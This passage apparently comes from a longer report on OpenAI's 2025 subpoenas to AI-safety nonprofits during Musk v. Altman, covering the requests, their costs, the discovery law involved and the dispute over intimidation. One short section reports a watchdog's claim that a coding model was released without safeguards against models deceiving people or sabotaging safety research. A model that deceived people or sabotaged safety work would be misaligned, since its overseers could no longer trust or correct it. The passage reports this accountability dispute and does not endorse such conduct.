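The deputy's involvement made the visit sound like police business, an impression that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later tried to correct. Kwon said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor for delivering legal papers, and that deputies often do such work part-time. He said he had also learned that someone called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise".

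Calvin's account partly supports this. Al-Sibai reports in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* that Calvin had received odd calls for several days before the deputy came to him in Washington, DC. These may well have been the calls Kwon meant. Neither man has said what the caller told Calvin, so Calvin could easily have answered and still not known that a subpoena was coming.

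Johnston was travelling in California when a man from a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations came to his home in Oklahoma. Johnston learned of the visit from his roommate and eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and an identical one for The Midas Project.

Landymore's headline about "threats and demands" at critics' houses overstates what happened at Calvin's and Johnston's homes. Neither has described a verbal threat, and Johnston was not home at the time. They object mainly to the contents of the subpoenas, and to OpenAI sending someone to their homes when it could have written to their organisations.

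### The nine requests to Encode and Calvin

Kwon published the requests on 10 October 2025, after Calvin had described some of them on X. They refer repeatedly to "You or ENCODE", so the list probably comes from Calvin's personal subpoena. In paraphrase, OpenAI asked for:

1. Documents about any part that Musk, his companies or his associates had played in founding Encode.
2. Documents about any part that Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute had played in Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit.
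3. Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and any documents that mentioned those messages.
4. Documents about any gift, grant, loan or investment that Musk had made or considered making to Encode or Calvin, directly or through someone else.
5. Enough documents to identify everyone who had ever funded Encode, with the date and amount of each contribution.
6. All documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and about any change to it.
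7. All documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI, including any part that Musk had played in Encode's work on the bill.
8. Documents about any part that Musk had played in An Open Letter to OpenAI.
9. All documents and communications about the February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, or any other attempt to buy the company or part of it.

Five of the requests concern Encode's dealings with Musk or a few other named parties. A group with no such dealings could answer most of these in a sentence, and Calvin told the San Francisco Standard that no documents connecting Encode with Musk or Zuckerberg existed. The request about Encode's founding was an odd one to send Calvin. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Sneha Revanur started the organisation in 2020, when she was 15, and that Calvin joined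 in 2024.

Musk's early funding of the Future of Life Institute may be why OpenAI grouped it with him and Meta. But Encode and the institute are both AI safety groups and could have many ordinary reasons to discuss OpenAI. Encode's public denials covered Musk and Meta but not the institute.

The other four requests are much broader. In the one about funders, OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" the information, so Encode might have needed only a single list to answer it. But that list would have named every donor, including those with no connection to Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in its competitors. According to Al-Sibai, she had in mind Musk, Zuckerberg and possibly two investors in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar.

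The request about governance does not mention Musk. Encode had opposed the restructuring since December 2024, so the request would have covered almost everything the group wrote on the subject, including drafts of its brief and emails to allies and journalists. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so it could mostly learn from Encode what its critics were saying to one another.

Musk had certainly made the bid, but the request about it was worded broadly enough to include two colleagues emailing each other about a news story. The request may also have lost most of its force within weeks. On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles evidence disputes for the trial judge, blocked OpenAI for the time being from further discovery into the bid and Meta's part in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

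### SB 53

Calvin objected most strongly to the request about SB 53. The bill required large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protected whistleblowers. Encode was one of the groups lobbying for it, and California's legislature was still debating it when the deputy served Calvin with the subpoena.

OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom's office, asking California to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Goldman reports that Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important parts of the law. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said its comments were an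 attempt to harmonise the bill with other standards.

Calvin said that OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request asks for "all" communications about SB 53, which would include any messages he had exchanged with these people about the bill, although it does not list them. Those messages might have revealed which legislators were undecided and what compromises Encode would accept. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that some of the messages involved former OpenAI employees. People who talk to a lobbyist about protecting whistleblowers may have particular reasons to want privacy.

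The request mentioned Musk only as an example of what OpenAI wanted, so it would have covered a message between Calvin and a state senator even if neither had ever contacted Musk. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard, and that lawyers then negotiate over what the recipient will produce.

Little of this was public at first. The San Francisco Standard's September article described the requests about Musk and Zuckerberg, so readers could reasonably think the subpoena covered nothing else. Calvin told Goldman that he had held back the details about SB 53 because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September, and Calvin posted his account on 10 October, partly because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written that the company "worked to improve" the law.

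### What OpenAI asked the other groups

Johnston's subpoena was largely the same as Calvin's. OpenAI asked about any relationship with Musk or Meta, the source and amount of all The Midas Project's funding, and possible investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. It also asked for everything the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure. The subpoena did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he published it.

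The governance request was probably a heavier burden for The Midas Project than for Encode, because much of Johnston's research for The OpenAI Files concerned how the company was run. He wrote that OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. In a later interview he said OpenAI was "asking for every former employee we had spoken to". His first version is more accurate, because OpenAI requested documents that would have contained the names, not a list of them.

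Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology received requests about two California bills that were no longer under consideration. One was SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The other was AB 501, which was more clearly connected to the dispute with Musk because OpenAI already suspected that he was linked to the group behind it. The Verge and Page both mention these requests, but OpenAI has published only Calvin's and Johnston's subpoenas, not this one.

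The San Francisco Foundation's subpoena included a few questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and a request for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. Judith Bell of the foundation told The Verge this was "clearly a fishing expedition" to discover the coalition's strategy. She also said foundation representatives had met OpenAI months earlier and told the company they had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

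According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had also raised the question informally on a call with nonprofits, when one of its representatives suggested that competitors were funding some of them and asked those groups to "reveal themselves". But Johnston said that OpenAI had never asked him whether Musk funded The Midas Project, and that he would gladly have answered.

According to Page, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for information about OpenAI's governance and about all their funders. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, called the subpoenas to the institute and Tegmark "quite broad", but did not describe specific requests. The evidence that the subpoenas covered both topics is therefore fairly strong for four or five of the groups, and much weaker for the institute and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit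 Integrity.

### What the groups handed over

Encode gave OpenAI nothing, according to Calvin. The group's lawyers sent a formal objection saying that Encode would not produce documents and that Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had "not said anything since."

Kwon's account differs from Calvin's mainly in tone. He said the lawyers on both sides had been civil and professional, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests. He wrote that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but "discovery is now closed, and that's that". Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection, and both accounts can be true if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent it.

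The outcome for The Midas Project is less clear. Johnston hired a lawyer and compared notes with other recipients, and learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. The Verge says he had avoided providing "the full extent" of what OpenAI wanted, so he may have provided some of it. He had already said publicly that his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

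Bell and Aguirre criticised the subpoenas without saying how their organisations had responded. Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity have not given a detailed public account of their responses. Encode's experience therefore does not show that OpenAI received nothing from anyone.

OpenAI tried much harder to get documents from Meta than from the nonprofits. It subpoenaed Meta on 18 June 2025 and received objections two weeks later. It then discussed them with Meta four times and asked the court to order Meta to comply, according to Quartz. Press accounts of the nonprofits' subpoenas describe no similar request to the court. OpenAI had better evidence about Meta, so it may have considered Meta more important. But its treatment of Encode suggests it did not think the missing documents were worth fighting for in court.

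### The costs

Nobody has published a legal bill, so there is no reliable figure for the total cost of the subpoenas. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that searching an organisation's records and preparing detailed answers would be expensive, and that asking a judge to cancel a subpoena would cost about as much.

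Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, said the group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year and that OpenAI could have checked this in the group's tax filing. A $20,000 legal bill, the low end of Calvin's range, would have been more than a quarter of that income. How Johnston paid for his lawyer is not public.

The main burden on Encode was probably lost staff time. It had three full-time employees, not including Revanur, who was still at college. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and told the San Francisco Standard that he was spending much of his time on lawyers and reporters. He said that if the aim was to make Encode's work harder, he would not pretend that "it didn't have any success". This is fairly credible, since a campaigner would normally rather say that the pressure had achieved nothing. He did not say how many hours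 he lost or what work Encode had to drop.

Bell, of the much larger San Francisco Foundation, was more worried about what the press was covering. She complained that reporters were writing about the subpoenas when they could have been writing about who would control OpenAI's charitable assets. The attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring at the time.

The requests were so broad that, if Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would also have learned who had spoken to its critics in confidence and what they had said. The OpenAI Files relies on published sources, but its authors also spoke confidentially with former employees and others close to OpenAI, according to The Verge. The correspondence about the open letter contained private details about its signatories.

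Former employees had some reason to fear being identified as sources after the threats in OpenAI's old exit agreements, and many still held its shares. No one has reported that OpenAI identified a source through a subpoena, or that anyone refused to talk to the groups afterwards. But people who decide not to speak to a watchdog rarely announce it, so any deterrent effect would be hard to detect.

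Johnston also said that after receiving the subpoenas he tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told The Verge. Landymore says news coverage of the subpoenas had deterred the insurers.

Insurers are wary of anyone who applies for legal cover just after becoming involved in a legal dispute, so they might have refused Johnston whatever the subpoena said and whoever sent it. The refusal was still serious, because a watchdog that publishes accusations against large companies always risks being sued, and without insurance a single lawsuit could bankrupt The Midas Project. No insurer has publicly confirmed Johnston's account.

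Most of what is known about the costs comes from the recipients, who had an interest in presenting themselves as victims. The main exceptions are the texts of Calvin's and Johnston's subpoenas, which OpenAI itself published. They show that answering in full would have taken a good deal of work. But recipients could reduce that work by objecting, as Encode did, so the requests are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what each group spent.

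### What the groups did next

Several of the groups continued to criticise OpenAI. Calvin's thread spread widely in October 2025, and Johnston followed it with his own. The next month, Not For Private Gain, in which Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had been involved, published a statement criticising the final terms of the restructuring. Johnston also discussed the subpoenas on a podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed.

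The San Francisco Foundation's coalition still had more than 60 members in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The coalition was preparing to press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its assets, most of which were shares in OpenAI, in case the value of AI companies collapsed. One member, the community organising network PICO California, had accepted a $450,000 grant from the OpenAI Foundation. PICO's director said the money came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

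In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect in January. The law requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish and forbids them to mislead the public about whether they are complying. The plans must explain how the developers will prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

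The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released. Altman had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own plan required extra safeguards to keep a model in this category from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

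*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company admitted that the wording of its plan was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability, but said that indirect tests and its internal experts supported its conclusion. Calvin replied on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

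The Midas Project had a reasonable complaint about the process, because OpenAI could have clarified its plan before the release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on how the disputed wording should be read. A violation could bring penalties in the millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In August 2026, OpenAI publicly supported SB 53 and asked California to add rules to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had asked Calvin for all his communications about the bill.

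The subpoenas clearly did not silence Encode, The Midas Project or the San Francisco Foundation. There is less evidence about Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and none about groups that the subpoenas may have deterred from joining the campaign. Johnston thought he might have given in if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

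## What the law lets a company demand from outside critics

Encode refused to give OpenAI any documents, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. This was possible because lawyers in a federal case can ask for much more than a judge would order anyone to hand over. The limits come from Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which defines what evidence a party may seek, and Rule 45, which governs subpoenas. The First Amendment adds another limit when the recipient is a political group.

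### From subpoena to court order

Any lawyer who may practise in the court hearing a case can issue and sign a subpoena without first showing it to a judge. Judges once approved each subpoena, and court clerks later gave lawyers blank forms to fill in, but lawyers have been able to issue their own since 1991, according to the rule and committee notes reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Rule 45. Subpoena*. A lawyer must send the other parties a copy of a subpoena before serving it, so Musk's lawyers should have seen OpenAI's demands before the nonprofits did.

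Any adult who is not a party to the case can deliver a subpoena, including a sheriff's deputy or a private investigator. The recipient has to produce only documents in their own "possession, custody, or control". This gives OpenAI an ordinary reason to subpoena Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston separately from their organisations, since an organisation may not control the messages on an employee's own phone.

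The demand must also fall within Rule 26. According to EDRM's *Rule 26*, a party may seek any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence in the case and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, a court considers:

- how important the issues are and how much money is at stake;
- what resources each side has, and how easily it can get the information;
- how much the evidence would help to settle the dispute;
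- whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

Relevance is fairly easy to show, because the material need not be admissible at trial. But a judge must limit a demand if the party making it could get the same information more cheaply or conveniently elsewhere. Musk and xAI were parties to the lawsuit, so OpenAI could ask them directly whom they had funded.

Jason Kwon of OpenAI argued that Encode had exposed itself to "standard legal processes" by filing an amicus brief. Michael Page, a former litigator, replied that an amicus is not a party, thezvi reports. Neither point settles much, because OpenAI could subpoena anyone who held relevant documents, whether or not they had filed a brief. Either way, its requests had to cover a relevant subject.

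A recipient who objects must do so in writing within 14 days, or by the production deadline if that comes sooner. Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court* explains that the recipient then doesn't have to comply unless a court orders it. The lawyers who sent the subpoena can negotiate, give up or ask a judge to compel production, as OpenAI did with Meta.

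The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. The judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material, imposes an undue burden or leaves too little time to comply. Ignoring a subpoena is dangerous because courts often treat a late objection as no objection, and they can hold someone who disobeys in contempt, even though a lawyer, not a judge, issued it. The drafting committee advised judges to use the contempt power "very sparingly" when a lawyer has overreached.

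Disputes over these subpoenas normally go to the federal court where the recipient must comply, not the one hearing the lawsuit. A party cannot make anyone deliver documents more than 100 miles from where they live, work or regularly do business. OpenAI would probably have had to ask a judge in Oklahoma to enforce its subpoena against Johnston, and a judge in Washington, DC, to enforce the one against Calvin. Either judge could have sent the dispute to California if the recipient agreed or the circumstances were exceptional. This arrangement spares small groups from litigating on the other side of the country, but it also made it harder for the nonprofits to have one judge review all of the subpoenas together.

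### Who pays

Lawyers who issue a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient. If they don't, the court must penalise them or their client, and the penalty may include the recipient's lost earnings and legal fees. Under Rule 26, a lawyer who signs a discovery request also certifies that its purpose is not to harass anyone or drive up costs. If a judge orders an outsider to produce documents, the order must protect the outsider from significant expense.

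All of these protections depend on a judge getting involved. According to guidance from U.S. Courts, the protection against expense technically begins only after the recipient has objected and the other side has asked a court to compel production. The guidance describes court decisions as somewhat inconsistent. Many courts count the labour of finding and reviewing documents as an expense, and this may include lawyers' fees for checking whether any are privileged. Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018) also found that courts applied the rule's protections inconsistently.

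Encode kept its documents, but no one had to reimburse it for the cost of resisting the subpoena because no judge issued an order. It could have asked a court to penalise OpenAI's lawyers, but that would have meant more legal work with no guarantee of success. Encode had free lawyers, but a group without them would have had to pay for its own.

Even a demand that would fail in court takes time to answer. The recipient's lawyer has to study each request, find out roughly what documents exist, consider which might be privileged and write objections before the deadline. A recipient who withholds documents as privileged must also describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. If a request covers "all" communications on a subject, describing the withheld documents could take days. According to the committee's notes, however, a recipient can seek protection from this work by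 objecting that the subpoena is too broad.

OpenAI could have reduced these costs by limiting its requests or paying the nonprofits' legal fees. Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann suggested that it could have shown good faith by offering to cover those fees (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

### The right to keep an association private

Associational privilege is the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. It comes from *NAACP v. Alabama*, a 1958 Supreme Court case. Alabama was trying to stop the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its records. The NAACP produced most of them but withheld the names of its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

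The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. The group had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals, threats and hostility. The justices concluded that people may be unable to associate freely if the government can force a group to name its members. OpenAI is a private company, but it would need a court order to enforce a subpoena, and judges treat such an order as government action that the First Amendment restricts.

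The leading case on discovery in California's federal courts arose from Proposition 8, the state's 2008 ballot measure banning same-sex marriage. Two couples sued to overturn the ban, and the measure's official supporters joined the case to defend it. The couples demanded the supporters' communications about the measure, including internal discussions of campaign strategy. The trial judge examined a sample of 60 documents and ordered the supporters to hand over 21.

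The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, blocked that order. Writing for the court, Fisher (2010), in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, set out a test with two steps:

1. The group must first offer evidence that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, cost it members or otherwise discourage people from taking part.
2. The party seeking the documents must then show a need for them that outweighs this harm. The judge considers how important the lawsuit is, how central the information is to it, whether a less intrusive source exists and how seriously disclosure would affect First Amendment rights.

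At the second step, the information must be "highly relevant", a stricter standard than Rule 26's, and the request must be carefully tailored. A group can meet the first step more easily than *NAACP* might suggest, because it doesn't need evidence of violence or lost jobs. The Proposition 8 supporters had argued mainly that disclosure would discourage people from joining campaigns and speaking frankly within them.

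But the ruling protected only private, internal communications about a campaign's strategy and messages. Later in the same lawsuit, the measure's supporters subpoenaed groups that had campaigned against it, including the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties organisation. Like Encode, these groups were not parties to the case in which they were subpoenaed. A magistrate judge ordered them to produce unprivileged documents containing arguments for or against the measure, and the trial judge upheld the order in *Perry et al v. Schwarzenegger et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2010).

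The trial judge did this even though the supporters had made only a "minimal" showing of relevance, according to eDiscovery Law's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger, 2010 WL 1135781 (N.D. Cal. Mar. 22, 2010)* (2010). But the court reduced the groups' work. They had to review only documents that matched a few search terms, and they did not have to list what they withheld as privileged. One group could search its central server and skip 75 individual hard drives.

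The groups appealed, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because an outsider normally cannot appeal a discovery order without first disobeying it and being held in contempt. The ACLU of Northern California then agreed to turn over documents so the trial could reach a decision. It still considered the appeal a victory because the judges had recognised that private communications between coalition partners could be protected too. That would matter to Encode and the other groups that wrote joint letters about OpenAI.

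Refusing a subpoena may not always be safe for a campaign group. The federal trial court that heard *Musk v. Altman* had made outsiders search their files for material that barely mattered to the lawsuit.

In 2021 the Supreme Court strengthened the protection for donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. It struck down, by six votes to three, a California requirement that charities give the state attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was important, but found that the state collected these lists from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start investigations. Rob Bonta, the attorney general named in the case, later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

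The majority held that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its need for the information, though it need not choose the least intrusive option. A promise to keep the names confidential did not solve the problem, because donors might still be afraid to give. The ruling only partly helps Encode, because California had demanded lists from every charity in advance, whereas OpenAI sent its requests to particular groups in a particular lawsuit. The Court itself mentioned subpoenas as a more targeted way to get donor information.

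### Three requests to Encode

OpenAI's requests to Encode about gifts from Musk, about all of its funders and about SB 53 each raise different problems. A judge in Washington, D.C., would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's test, but courts elsewhere weigh similar factors, and the Supreme Court's decisions apply everywhere.

OpenAI's most defensible request was for information about Musk's gifts, including any he had only considered making. Its counterclaims accused Musk of running a harassment campaign, so evidence that he had paid one of OpenAI's critics might have supported them. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek information from outsiders about the alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and had a sound basis. Even thezvi, who strongly criticised the subpoenas, did not fault OpenAI for asking about the gifts.

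Grimmelmann was less convinced, telling Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links were so speculative. Although OpenAI could also have asked Musk, checking with the supposed recipient is reasonable because someone accused of secretly financing a campaign may not be the most reliable source.

The privilege would give Encode little help here, because the request named one possible donor, Musk, who was already in the lawsuit. The burden was also small if Calvin was right that no gifts from Musk existed. A judge would probably have enforced this request, perhaps after trimming the part about gifts that Musk had only considered.

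The request for all of Encode's funders is much harder to defend. OpenAI's best argument is that Musk could have given money through an intermediary whose name the company's lawyers did not know. The search might also have been easy. But if Calvin's account is right, most of the donors it revealed could not have had anything to do with Musk.

OpenAI publicly explained the request as a search for backers with stakes in its competitors. That explanation made the request look even broader, because a donor's shares in Anthropic would prove nothing about Musk's conduct.

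Encode would still have needed evidence that disclosure would discourage donors. It could have offered sworn statements from donors who worked in AI, or hoped to, and did not want OpenAI to know they had funded a campaign against it. The risk to these donors was far less serious than what the NAACP's members faced, but it could have been enough for the first step of the *Perry* test. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it needed every name when its public evidence of a link to Musk was a similarity of views.

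A judge would probably have allowed a much narrower version of the request. The judge could have limited it to donors with known ties to Musk, or asked Encode for a sworn statement that it had none. The judge could also have let only OpenAI's outside lawyers see the list, although donors might not have found that very reassuring.

OpenAI's request to Encode for everything about SB 53, an AI safety bill, is the weakest. *Musk v. Altman* was about the promises made in founding OpenAI as a charity and, in the counterclaims, Musk's attacks on OpenAI. Most of Encode's work on the bill could not have helped a court decide either side's claims.

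A judge could have rejected most of the request for that reason alone, without considering the First Amendment. A FindLaw commentary on *Perry* similarly argued that the appeals court should first have asked whether the campaign documents were relevant. Even proof that Musk had backed SB 53 might not have helped OpenAI much, because American law generally protects people from being sued for lobbying a legislature.

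The judge did not rule on the privilege. Encode's drafts and internal strategy discussions resembled the documents that *Perry* protected, but its messages to legislators would have been harder to withhold under it, since legislators are not normally part of a group's internal discussions. Relevance was Encode's better objection to handing over those messages.

OpenAI could defend the part of the request about any role Musk had played in Encode's work on the bill, although it had already asked about his involvement in Encode's lobbying concerning OpenAI. Kwon was right that lawyers usually negotiate over the word "all", and negotiation might well have narrowed this request to the part about Musk. But lawyers must avoid imposing an undue burden when they issue a subpoena, so they cannot leave all the narrowing to the recipient.

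### The August 2025 ruling

Critics of the subpoenas often cite a ruling by Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge in *Musk v. Altman*. On 9 July 2025 he had allowed discovery about Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets, and Quartz reported that OpenAI relied on this decision when it asked him to make Meta produce documents. The same day, Hixson also ordered OpenAI to give Musk information about Altman's dismissal, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

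Musk's lawyers opposed OpenAI's request for more evidence about the bid. According to Malay Mail (2025), they argued that Musk and xAI had already given OpenAI documents on the subject, and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to reject these arguments.

On 29 August Hixson ruled against OpenAI. Koenig reported that he blocked further discovery into the bid and any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, holding that this would have to wait. Field quotes Hixson as explaining that he reconsidered the earlier decision because he had now seen the scope of the discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

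That is clearly a criticism of how much OpenAI was asking for, but the decision was about the bid and its timing. Neither Koenig nor Field reports that Hixson mentioned the nonprofits, whose funding and work on SB 53 were not part of the dispute over Meta. His remark about "potential discovery" might have covered subpoenas to other outsiders, but it is not a ruling that they were improper.

Calvin was fairly careful, writing that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. Discussing the requests to Encode, thezvi went further and told OpenAI that the judge had admonished it for how far such attempts went. The ruling supports that stronger claim only indirectly. It would have helped Encode resist the request about the February bid, and it shows that Hixson was worried about overreach, but it did not decide whether OpenAI could ask about Encode's donors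 or lobbying.

Like Hixson, Gonzalez Rogers was losing patience. A month earlier, she had struck out 16 of OpenAI's defences in a two-page order and criticised both sides' handling of the case, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). The August ruling did not keep the bid out of the case for good. During Musk's cross-examination in April 2026, his lawyers failed to object to a document and accidentally opened the way for wide-ranging evidence about the bid, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (2026).

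No one has reported a court ruling on the subpoenas OpenAI sent to the nonprofits. A dispute over one of them could have gone to a different court from the one hearing Musk's lawsuit, so the record of that lawsuit might not show it. But Encode had no need to ask a judge to quash its subpoena, because OpenAI was not trying to enforce it.

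## Whether the subpoenas were intimidation

No court ruled on whether the subpoenas were intimidation, and OpenAI and its critics argued about it mostly on X and in the press. "Intimidation" can mean trying to frighten someone or actually frightening them, and OpenAI could have done either to small nonprofits without doing the other.

### OpenAI's defence

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in two posts on X in October 2025, which thezvi reproduced. He first argued that OpenAI had good reason to ask who else was working with Musk, who was suing the company, had tried to buy its assets during the lawsuit, and ran a competitor that would benefit if OpenAI did poorly.

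Encode had drawn attention by filing a brief on Musk's side. Kwon noted that the group had not fully disclosed its funding, and he found it strange for an AI safety organisation to support Musk. He described some of the other groups that then campaigned against the restructuring, including The Midas Project, as "suddenly newly formed".

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" over who funds them, The Decoder reports. Outsiders can indeed find out little, because American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names and a new group may not have filed any accounts yet. If a competitor were secretly paying for what looked like a citizens' campaign, the attorneys general and the public would want to know, and OpenAI might be unable to find out without a legal demand.

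As for the burden on the groups, Kwon said a subpoena is not an accusation, and recipients with no relevant information could simply say so. He thought critics who focused on the word "all", which lawyers normally negotiate over, were ignoring hundreds of other words that made OpenAI's interest in Musk clear.

Later reporting made it easier to believe that Musk would work against OpenAI in secret. According to ArcaMax, OpenAI drew attention in April 2026 to a New Yorker article which said that Musk had hired investigators to compile damaging research on Altman, partly by tracking his flights. This shows why OpenAI might suspect Musk of doing more than he did publicly, though it does not show that he paid any of the seven groups.

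### The complaint about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI had been asking about hidden funders for months before it served Encode. In spring 2025 O'Leary wrote to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the group behind AB 501. She asked its president, Jeffrey Gardner, for a meeting and the names of its funders. Becky Warren, the coalition's spokesperson, told Politico that Musk was not one of them. She named Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the former OpenAI employees, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024.

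OpenAI was not satisfied and tried to subpoena the coalition. In July 2025, O'Leary also asked the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules, to investigate, Newsmax reported. OpenAI alleged that the person nominally in charge of the coalition might be fictitious and that the group had failed to report lobbying payments related to the bill, according to BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules*. Gardner later spoke to the San Francisco Standard, so OpenAI was wrong if it meant that he did not exist, but his existence does not settle whether he really ran the coalition.

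It was reasonable to be suspicious of the coalition. It had incorporated too recently to have any tax filings to check, yet it had a prominent political law firm and had found a legislator to introduce a bill that could have stopped the restructuring. All of this costs money, and the two backers Warren named may not have been the only ones. Balaji's family had also appealed to Musk to look into his death, but that connection was not financial, and Politico found no other definite sign that Musk was involved with the coalition.

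A complaint to the commission was also a better way than a subpoena to find out who had paid for lobbying, because state officials would decide whether to investigate and had no commercial interest in what they learned.

### The critics' case

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that if OpenAI had only sent a subpoena to Encode's corporate address asking about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". But OpenAI also sent a deputy to his home and asked for his private messages about SB 53. He concluded that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all.

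The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes two guesses about the motive from Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project. OpenAI might have wanted to "map out who they needed to buy off", or to bury his group in paperwork during the critical weeks before the attorneys general made their decisions. Johnston also pointed out that OpenAI had boasted of "listening sessions" with civil society groups, but when he organised an open letter with many of the same groups, it sent him legal demands about the letter.

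Michael Page, the former litigator, wrote that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. He thought OpenAI had no basis for suspecting these groups beyond their opposition to the restructuring, and noted that Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had all publicly criticised Musk. He joked that Delaware's attorney general should expect a subpoena too, because she had also filed an amicus brief.

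Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation. He said either would amount to "an effective tax on criticism" because lawyers are expensive. He was not a neutral observer, since he had worked with several of the groups on the Not For Private Gain letter.

Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that such demands might be appropriate in a lawsuit between two corporate giants, but that it was "really oppressive" to aim them at nonprofits. His objection does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Kwon said groups with nothing to hide could simply say so, but they would need to be able to afford a lawyer to do that properly.

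### Achiam's dissent and Ngo's objection

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied publicly to Calvin in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He also thought the company had many constructive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53.

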